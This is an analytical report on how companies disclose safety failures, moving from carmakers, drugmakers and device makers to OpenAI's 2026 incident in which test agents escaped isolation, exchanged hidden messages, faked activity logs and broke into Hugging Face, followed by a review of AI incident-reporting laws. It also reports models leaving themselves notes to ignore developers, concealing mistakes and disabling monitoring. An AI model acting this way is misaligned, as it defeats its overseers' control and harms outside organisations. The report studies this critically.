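*Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* (Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang, 2020) uses a mathematical model to study how a regulator's openness about its investigations affects a carmaker's openness about defects. It compares the US and British policies but does not test them on recall data. The US regulator, NHTSA, announces investigations when it opens them. The British regulator collects similar information but told the researchers that it publishes nothing until it has investigated and found a defect, because it expects carmakers to cooperate more that way.

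In the model, a carmaker receives a private sign, such as test results or complaints, that a car may be defective, and either reports the possible defect or covers it up. If it reports, the regulator decides whether to spend the time and money to investigate immediately. If it covers up, the regulator still hears from drivers and may investigate later. The carmaker wants the highest profit, and the regulator wants the best outcome for society. The two policies differ only in whether customers hear about an investigation while it is going on.

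An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose customers' valuations of a car are spread evenly between zero and $50,000. At a price of $30,000, 40 per cent of them buy it. If news of an investigation lowers every valuation by $5,000, only the 30 per cent who used to value the car at $35,000 or more will buy it, so the carmaker loses a quarter of its sales while the investigation lasts. If the investigation lasts for a fifth of the time the car is on sale, the carmaker loses 5 per cent of its total sales, even if the car turns out to be safe. Under the British policy, it loses no sales during the investigation.

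A carmaker that hides a suspected defect risks a larger recall and more liability later, but only if the defect is real. When a serious defect has only a moderate chance of being real, the certain loss of sales from disclosing it can outweigh that risk, so a carmaker has a reason to hide its suspicion under the American policy but not under the British one. When a defect is very likely real but would do only moderate harm, the carmaker has a reason to hide it in both countries, because there is a good chance the regulator will never catch it.

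Cho and colleagues also found that the American regulator would be slower to investigate, since it too counts the lost sales as a cost. Announcing investigations left society better off only when the defect was likely, very harmful and expensive to repair. They made four recommendations. Two keep every investigation public:

- investigate the most dangerous suspected defects faster, to shorten the period of bad publicity;
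- tell customers how likely the defect is, for instance with colour codes, so that they do not overreact.

The others allow some secrecy. The regulator could investigate confidentially when a suspected defect might do serious harm, or it could keep the preliminary phase of every investigation private and announce only the second phase.

The model captures a real drawback of openness, and some of its assumptions have support. Studies have found that severe recalls reduce demand for a while. A 2019 study by Colak and Bray, which Cho and colleagues cite, found that carmakers start recalls more to avoid consumer complaints than to avoid a recall ordered by the government. If so, customers' reactions strongly influence the decision to recall.

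The evidence that the American policy causes cover-ups is thin. Cho and colleagues point out that most of the recent high-profile cover-ups, including GM's and Toyota's, came to light in the United States and not in Britain. But American prosecutors and injury lawyers are unusually good at forcing companies to release internal documents, so the United States may uncover more of what carmakers hide. GM's case also does not fit the model especially well. NHTSA considered investigating the ignition switch in 2007 and 2010 but decided against it both times, and GM's managers had other reasons to delay.

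Confidential investigations also have a drawback that the model largely omits. Drivers would keep using a car that the regulator suspected of a serious defect, and no outsider could complain if the regulator dropped the matter, as NHTSA did with Honda's missing claims.

### How long attention to safety lasts

In a 2015 article in *Organization Science*, Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler found that drug companies go back and forth between learning from serious errors and forgetting what they learned. A serious error draws a company's attention to safety, and further serious errors become less likely. Over time its attention returns to other goals, such as efficiency and new products, and the risk rises again.

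The early improvement could partly be a return to average, but the later deterioration is harder to explain that way. Several of the histories show the same pattern, including Boeing's in the years before the door plug blowout. The study measured errors, though, and a company can become careless without becoming secretive. It suggests that three years of monitoring may cover the period when a company is most careful anyway.

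Toffel and Short followed facilities for up to five years, but they estimated one average effect for the whole period, so their results cannot show how long improvement lasts. The 20 per cent average could reflect a steady improvement or a large early one that had disappeared by the fourth year.

### Late reports on medical devices

Medical devices allow a more direct measure of reporting lag, because the FDA's usual 30-day deadline runs from when the maker learns of an event. A 2025 study in *The BMJ* by Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined about 4.4 million reports sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. Makers filed 71 per cent on time. Another 4.5 per cent came between 31 and 180 days after the maker learned of the event, and 9.1 per cent came later than that. The rest had missing or invalid dates. Among reports with usable dates, about one in six was late, and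 most of the late ones were at least five months overdue.

Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests that a regulator could prevent many of them by dealing with a few companies. The deadline is unlikely to be too short, since most reports arrived on time. Large manufacturers send more reports of every kind, however, so a fair ranking needs the share of each company's reports that were late as well as the number. A large batch of late reports may also come from a company clearing a backlog, as Fiat Chrysler had to do.

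The study did not compare companies before and after a penalty, so it cannot show whether penalties made them report faster. It also counts only the reports that manufacturers eventually sent.

### Publicised penalties

Punishment may work partly by frightening other companies. The economist Matthew Johnson tested this in a 2020 article in the *American Economic Review*. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a certain amount. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff are much alike apart from the publicity, so Johnson could separate the effect of the press release from that of the violation.

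Johnson found that after a press release about one workplace, its peers improved their compliance substantially and had fewer injuries. He estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same effect as one press release. He also found signs that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers, who might read the news and complain, organise or leave.

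This is strong evidence that publicity improves safety at other companies, but much weaker evidence about honesty. Workers who have read about a penalty at a nearby company may be more willing to tip off an inspector, which would make hidden hazards easier to find. Their employer could respond by removing the hazards or by discouraging tips. Injury counts also depend partly on what employers record. Because the improvement occurred at other workplaces, it does not show what the penalised employer did next.

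### What the studies could not observe

Few studies follow companies that regulators punished specifically for concealment. The Audit Policy research covers facilities that reported their own violations, the device study covers companies that filed late for any reason, and the drug study starts from errors, most of which may have involved no concealment. Large penalties for concealment are rare, and they usually arrive together with new managers, a monitor, lawsuits and hostile press coverage. Even with data on every case, it would be hard to tell which of these had made a difference.

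None of the studies can count failures that stayed hidden. A researcher could get closer by starting from a record the company does not control. For example, if 50 families sued a carmaker over deaths in its cars and 40 of those claims appeared in the company's reports to NHTSA, the company reported 80 per cent of them. Repeating the check for claims made after a penalty would show whether the share had risen, and a comparison with carmakers that had not been punished would guard against mistaking a return to average for an effect of the penalty. The method would not work for near misses.

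## OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face

Researchers have studied self-reporting at thousands of factories, but the evidence on AI developers comes mainly from one recent case. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI announced its part in the break-in two days after its security staff noticed something wrong. Over the next two months it published much more about its models' misbehaviour than any law required, but it kept control of what outsiders could examine. California sued it in November and accused it of withholding information from state investigators.

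### Eight weeks of warnings

The models were working as agents, carrying out tasks by running commands and software themselves. OpenAI wanted to measure how well they could find and exploit security flaws, so it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Some tasks may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck found ways around the controls, left one another messages and searched online for ways to cheat on the test, which led them to Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the break-in said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

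Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission and exchange messages | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and staff trace it to agents in a security test | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
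| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal software store | Security staff and, a day later, the company that makes the software |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests | OpenAI |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents get online again and break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops the intrusion itself |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken in | The public, but not whose agent it was |
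| 19 and 20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents | OpenAI, which tells Hugging Face on 20 July |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

OpenAI told the public two days after the alert of 19 July, while Cruise took three weeks to describe how its car had dragged a pedestrian. But Hugging Face had found the intrusion first, had already announced it and was reconstructing the attack. In the simple model of reporting, OpenAI had little to gain from silence because discovery was likely.

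Counted from late May, the lag was about eight weeks. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand what it meant. But on 27 June its responders had traced suspicious activity to agents using such a board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. As at GM, different people each knew part of the story. Until 8 July, OpenAI's staff apparently thought they were dealing with a fault in their own network, not a danger to other companies. They reported the software flaw to its maker a day after finding the damage. They seem to have taken longer to understand the warnings than to report what they understood.

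OpenAI's first announcement is easier to fault. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described its test environment as "highly isolated" and explained how the agents had escaped it. It did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, although its staff had discovered only 16 days earlier that agents had taken over the same software. It called its findings preliminary, however, and on 5 August its staff told a security conference that agents had been exchanging messages since May. The rest came out on 26 August. OpenAI therefore provided the evidence that its first account was incomplete, whereas Cruise told NHTSA a week after its crash that it had no updates.

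### What OpenAI volunteered

OpenAI was already publishing some of its failures before the break-in became a scandal. On 20 July it described pausing a different unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to a public website, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, called it "one hell of a candid report". OpenAI traced the break-in to its own models that same day, so it had probably written most of the report beforehand. It was therefore already more open than most of its rivals before the scandal could have changed its behaviour.

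OpenAI did not have to publish its 37-page technical report of 26 August. California officials said the break-in fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's law on the largest AI developers. Much of the report was embarrassing. OpenAI disclosed the 27 June decision not to stop the test and admitted that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. But it limited the report to technical lessons and left its handling of the early warnings to a separate review, which was still under way.

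Five days before the report, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier, by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the request in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told him that such rules may be needed but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford them. OpenAI had used much the same argument against state rules in 2025. The request is weak evidence of honesty because a company gives up little by supporting a law before it passes, although the rule would have covered the kind of test that went wrong at OpenAI.

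On 16 September OpenAI published six more incidents and a procedure for reporting others. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review, and OpenAI then puts it on one of three tracks:

- it aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days;
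- it aims to publish cases that need a minor investigation within 12 business days;
- larger cases, generally complex ones that involve other organisations, take longer and have no fixed target.

In one of the six incidents, an unreleased model left itself notes to ignore its developers' instructions. OpenAI found 27 instances of this. Another model left itself instructions to conceal its mistakes. Others used login keys exposed online or uploaded files to public websites.

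Several of these incidents happened inside training runs, where only OpenAI could have seen them, so publishing them is a strong sign of honesty. But the incidents were fairly mild. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, thought none of them as serious as the break-in. Most violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy were minor too. The oldest incident dated from October 2025, so OpenAI may have known about it for up to 11 months. That is a long delay, but any company that clears a backlog will look slow, as GM did when it recalled old cars in 2014.

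OpenAI also searched its records for other organisations its agents had affected. On 28 July it had mentioned "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed login details on other services. By 26 September it had warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Four were Australian government bodies, as Zahn noted in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. The two figures are not directly comparable because the second covers more kinds of activity. The review involved about 50 petabytes of data, and OpenAI expected it to take months. It still considered the Hugging Face break-in the most severe case it had found, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

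The notices are probably the best evidence that OpenAI became more open. Some of the 100 organisations may never have noticed the agents, and most would have struggled to trace them to OpenAI. Like Ford in its audit of failed software repairs, OpenAI was searching records that only it held. It was also under investigation by then, so it had to expect the state to ask for the same records.

### What the outside reviewers could examine

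OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine what its agents had done. Three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, using AI tools for much of the analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The reviewers took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited them back twice and supplied more data when they pointed out gaps.

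OpenAI chose the dates the reviewers could cover, 26 June to 13 July. That period began a month after a team at OpenAI had seen agents online without permission and ended six days before the alert that led to the announcement. OpenAI also limited the review to seven questions about the agents. The terms excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of its own investigation and its planned remedies (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a description of the terms. The reviewers wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

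Under these terms the reviewers could establish what the agents did, but they could not ask what OpenAI's managers knew in May and June or why the managers acted as they did. Judging whether a company concealed something depends on those facts. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode AI, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the report was good but hardly touched on OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

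Cruise paid Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's lawyers reconstructed hour by hour what Cruise's leaders knew. METR's reviewers took no fee, but they could not investigate OpenAI's leaders. Boeing, by contrast, could not choose which weeks of the door plug's history the NTSB examined. A reader on the forum LessWrong made the same comparison in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, and criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. METR has since called for investigations that look for root causes and test whether a developer's remedies would address them, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*.

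### The German website

In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki in May and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI had not disclosed this, though it had published its technical report days earlier. The public evidence does not show whether OpenAI knew about the incident and left it out. It was still working through its records, so the reporters may have found the incident before OpenAI did.

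OpenAI responded by promising the reporting procedure that it published on 16 September, and conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The procedure was therefore partly a reaction to embarrassing press coverage. No law requires OpenAI to follow it, and OpenAI itself decides whether something counts as an incident, how much investigation it needs and whether legal or security reasons justify a delay. Outsiders never see the cases it decides not to publish. Novartis's promise to tell the FDA about credible allegations has the same weakness.

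The targets of six and 12 business days also do not apply to the cases that outsiders most need to hear about. The break-in at Hugging Face and the German takeover both affected other organisations, so the new procedure would probably put them on the slow track. The procedure allows an early notice before an investigation ends, which could fill that gap if OpenAI uses it. Outsiders can check the shorter targets only if OpenAI publishes the date someone first flagged each case.

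Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that OpenAI took this step voluntarily because the industry has no common standard for disclosure. This is a fair defence, since a company cannot comply with a standard that does not exist. But it does not explain why an outsider could not help choose which cases to publish in the meantime.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had broken its rules on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI accused the three, who worked on safety, of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

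No public information shows what they shared, so the public can't tell whether they were exposing a concealed problem. A developer has good reasons to keep some information secret, such as unfixed security flaws or details that would help a competitor copy a model. An employee who gave such information to an outsider would deserve dismissal at most companies, even with a good motive.

The dismissals may still make other employees more cautious. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had told staff that they could appeal to senior leaders if they disagreed with a decision not to publish an incident. An employee who loses that internal appeal can drop the matter or go outside the company, and staff had now seen three colleagues lose their jobs for allegedly going outside. Researchers who read the models' reasoning are also the most likely to notice the kinds of incident OpenAI published in September. The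 way OpenAI's managers treat the next employee who disagrees with them will show whether they respond to internal concerns better than managers at Mitsubishi and Boeing did.

### California's lawsuit

In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the break-in. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

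Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports two allegations by Bonta that directly concern honesty. Bonta says OpenAI officials told his office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He also says it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

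The first allegation partly counts in OpenAI's favour, because Bonta got the figure from OpenAI. But 80 is many more than the six incidents it described to the public in September. One published report may cover several losses of control, and OpenAI has published other findings since, so the gap is smaller than those numbers suggest. The second allegation, if true, is worse, because a company that publishes selected cases but withholds the full list from an investigator is choosing which of its failures people can judge. OpenAI may have had good reasons to redact some records, such as protecting other companies whose security flaws were still unfixed, but it gave none in the replies that reporters quoted.

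OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and the new reporting framework. He also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. That last claim contradicts Bonta's account of the subpoenas, and a court may have to decide which is right. On 22 November Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

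Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could reach a much larger sum by counting violations another way, for instance by the number of people misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the practices and a judge to order it to change them. As in GM's case, a court order to change the practices could matter more than the fine.

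### What other developers may learn

Some of the lawsuit's evidence came from OpenAI's own publications. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited OpenAI's finding, in a research report a month later, that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta accuses OpenAI of ignoring signs of trouble in the weeks before the break-in, and OpenAI had described several such signs in its August report. Ruberry (2026), in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI*, reports that the company's notices to the 100 organisations had also added to its legal risks.

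A lawyer at another developer could conclude that publishing less is safer. The simple model shows how this could affect reports of incidents that outsiders are unlikely to discover. Suppose a model in training disables part of its monitoring but harms no one, and there is a 0.05 chance that outsiders ever learn of it. If the company would lose 10 from bad publicity by admitting the incident, and another 50 if it were caught hiding it, the expected loss from hiding it is 0.05 × 60, or 3. A company that weighed only these losses would already stay silent. If a state starts quoting such admissions in lawsuits, the loss from admitting the incident might rise to 40, while the expected loss from hiding it would rise only to 0.05 × 90, or 4.5.

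Developers that report such near misses must therefore have other reasons, such as goodwill, influence over future rules or a belief that others need the warning. The lawsuit makes reporting near misses more expensive. It matters much less for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, because the victim is likely to find out anyway.

METR's reviewers worried about the same effect. They wrote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Dependence on a company's permission can therefore affect reviewers even when they take no fee from it.

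Developers could also draw the opposite lesson from the lawsuit. Bonta's complaint is largely about what OpenAI did and the assurances it gave, and he can hardly ignore public admissions. Officials similarly used Coors's and Boeing's disclosures against them. But Bonta is also suing over what OpenAI allegedly held back. A developer that reported more fully, answered its subpoenas and made fewer promises about safety would have given him less to complain about. The lesson developers draw will probably depend on whether the court or a settlement gives OpenAI any credit for what it published.

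### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon after OpenAI did. By early September, Mission Local reported, the public knew that AI systems at both companies had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Nobody had punished either company for its AI incidents.

Anthropic had also disclosed a problem before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to KQED, a researcher had asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for. Meta's disclosure is more surprising, given what its employees have alleged about its research on children. The 2019 privacy order covers only personal data, so it did not require the disclosure.

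These disclosures make it harder to conclude that OpenAI was open because of its own scandal. The break-in may have led every developer to search its records for similar behaviour, much as publicity about a penalty at one workplace improved safety at others. It also made all of them more likely to be found out, because a company that is broken into now has reason to ask whether an AI developer's agent was responsible. OpenAI published more than Anthropic or Meta, but it had a larger failure to explain and an attorney general investigating it.

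In late July, KQED listed Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers as companies that had disclosed no such failures, but noted that some might still have happened. Within weeks, Meta had incidents to disclose. The other companies' silence is therefore only weak evidence that their models behave better, and it raises the question of how hard they have looked for failures.

### Before any penalty

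At GM, Boeing and GSK, a settlement divides the company's conduct before punishment from its conduct afterwards. OpenAI had no settlement as of early December 2026, when the lawsuit was less than three weeks old and no court had imposed a penalty. Its disclosures since July show how it behaves during an investigation, when a good record might reduce its punishment. Other companies, including GM in 2014, were also unusually open at that stage.

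It is also too early to tell whether OpenAI reports failures faster. Less than five months have passed since the break-in, so any failure it has learned of and disclosed since then must have a lag shorter than that. The incident in Germany took about four months to come out, and the oldest of the September incidents took about 11 months.

The lawsuit could eventually provide a better test. If it reaches the stage where each side must hand over documents, the state may obtain a full list of incidents with the date OpenAI learned of each. Anyone with that list could work out what share OpenAI had published, how quickly, and whether the share rose for incidents it discovered after the case ended. A settlement before then could keep the list private.

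## What AI developers are required to report

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California already had a law on AI safety incidents, but it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed that law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has a broader rule with much larger fines.

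### Who must report under SB 53

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

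The threshold measures how much computing a model needed, not how dangerous it is, so a model trained more efficiently could fall outside the law even if it is as capable as those the law covers. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving such models but does not require it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change these definitions.

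Lawmakers narrowed the bill before passing it. To address opponents' objections, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

A developer must report only a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
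- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

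The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

Although the reporting deadline starts on discovery, a developer must first judge whether an event meets the definition. It could argue, as Facebook did about its photo fault, that it had discovered nothing reportable until it finished deciding. That could give it more room to delay than drug companies have under the FDA's similar rules.

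A report under SB 53 can be short. The developer must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to give the date it learned of the incident, so a reader could not tell from the required items whether it met the deadline. The state could ask for that date on its form. Developers may correct a report when they learn more but, unlike carmakers, they don't have to.

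### Why the break-in did not qualify

Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold". The quoted remark does not include his reasons, but most of them follow from the text of the law.

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control or the theft of model weights only if it kills or injures someone. The agents also carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the acts in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. But nobody was hurt, and nothing made public suggests damage near the definition's $1 billion threshold.

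The deception clause comes closest to applying, because it does not require an injury. METR found that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI could have invoked the exception for tests, but it fits badly because the test was meant to elicit hacking, not the deception of OpenAI. A better argument for OpenAI was that the deception did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk, since the agents were trying to cheat on a test. A critic could reply that about 700 agents attacking another company against their developer's wishes is the kind of behaviour that could lead to a catastrophe.

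Snow's reading is therefore reasonable, but others are possible. The developer makes this judgment first and holds most of the evidence. Members of the public can also file reports through the state's portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, so Hugging Face could have reported the attack. However, a victim can't easily know whether a model has deceived its developer. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

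Apart from the deception clause, SB 53 requires reports only after people have been hurt or property damage has reached $1 billion. Outsiders would probably learn of those events anyway. In the simple model of reporting, a legal duty matters most when a failure is hard for outsiders to find, but SB 53 lets developers decide whether to report most failures of that kind.

### The state's defence of a narrow rule

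A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to collect a report on every security breach at an AI company. Newsom's office added that the law was designed to be updated as threats change.

The defence has some merit. Technology companies constantly face attempted intrusions, and an office that received a report on each one could miss the few that matter. But break-ins by a company's own AI are much rarer than ordinary break-ins, and a rule could cover only the rarer kind.

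The narrow definition also works against one of the law's aims. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, that SB 53 was meant to produce evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. The law did not require companies to report any of the break-outs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in summer 2026, so the state received the best evidence of the year because companies chose to publish it.

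State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and had a reason to defend the bill.

### Summaries of internal risk

Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This duty comes closest to covering what happened at OpenAI, where the agents were running inside the company. But a company could accurately summarise its assessment of the risk without mentioning a particular failure.

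SB 53 exempts these summaries and the incident reports from California's public records law, so the public can't read them, though it can read carmakers' defect reports. The state may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering trade secrets and security.

Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. The ban could apply to a company that publicly played down a dangerous failure, even one it did not have to report.

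### Which employees the law protects

SB 53 prohibits AI developers from retaliating against employees who report a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons.

The protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Staff are also protected only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The three researchers who left OpenAI in October 2026 had allegedly shared information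 with an outside safety organisation, which is not on that list. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, outside organisations that evaluate models are not protected from retaliation either.

Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee each month on its response and share the concern with officers and directors every quarter. At Mitsubishi and Boeing, warnings reached managers who did too little about them, and this rule makes it harder for a company's leaders to say they never heard about a problem. But it covers only catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53, so a warning about a smaller failure could still stop with a manager.

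### The $1 million cap

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less also has to report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

Suppose a known incident would cost a developer $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If the only extra cost of hiding it is the $1 million fine, reporting is cheaper only when the chance of discovery exceeds 20 / (20 + 1), or about 95 per cent. Being caught would also damage the company's reputation, so the real threshold is lower, but the fine itself adds little incentive to report.

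### New York and Illinois

All three states require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Hochul's office said the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, which leaves room for a company to delay that decision, as GM did.

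Amendments in early 2026 brought New York's definitions close to California's, so a break-in that harmed nobody might not be reportable there either, in which case New York's shorter deadline would not apply.

Illinois enacted its law, SB 315, in 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that OpenAI backed the New York and Illinois laws, which have stronger requirements than SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus that developers should have to publish safety frameworks. A framework describes how a company plans to manage risks, so it can't replace a report of what went wrong.

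### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, which it presumes to carry "systemic risk" if their training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Serious incidents include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Companies must report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

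The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. After learning that their model was involved, companies that sign the Code have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. They must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the EU AI Act.

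The code treats cyberattacks as a kind of serious cybersecurity breach, so the Hugging Face break-in fits the code much better than it fits SB 53. It is less clear whether the reporting duty covers a model that a company is still testing, because the Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market.

The reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when it took effect. The Commission gained the power to fine them on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the break-in. A fine can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. If the company would lose €20 million once an incident became known, the maximum fine would make reporting it cheaper than hiding it whenever the chance of discovery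 exceeded about 3 per cent.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Large developers of frontier models | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
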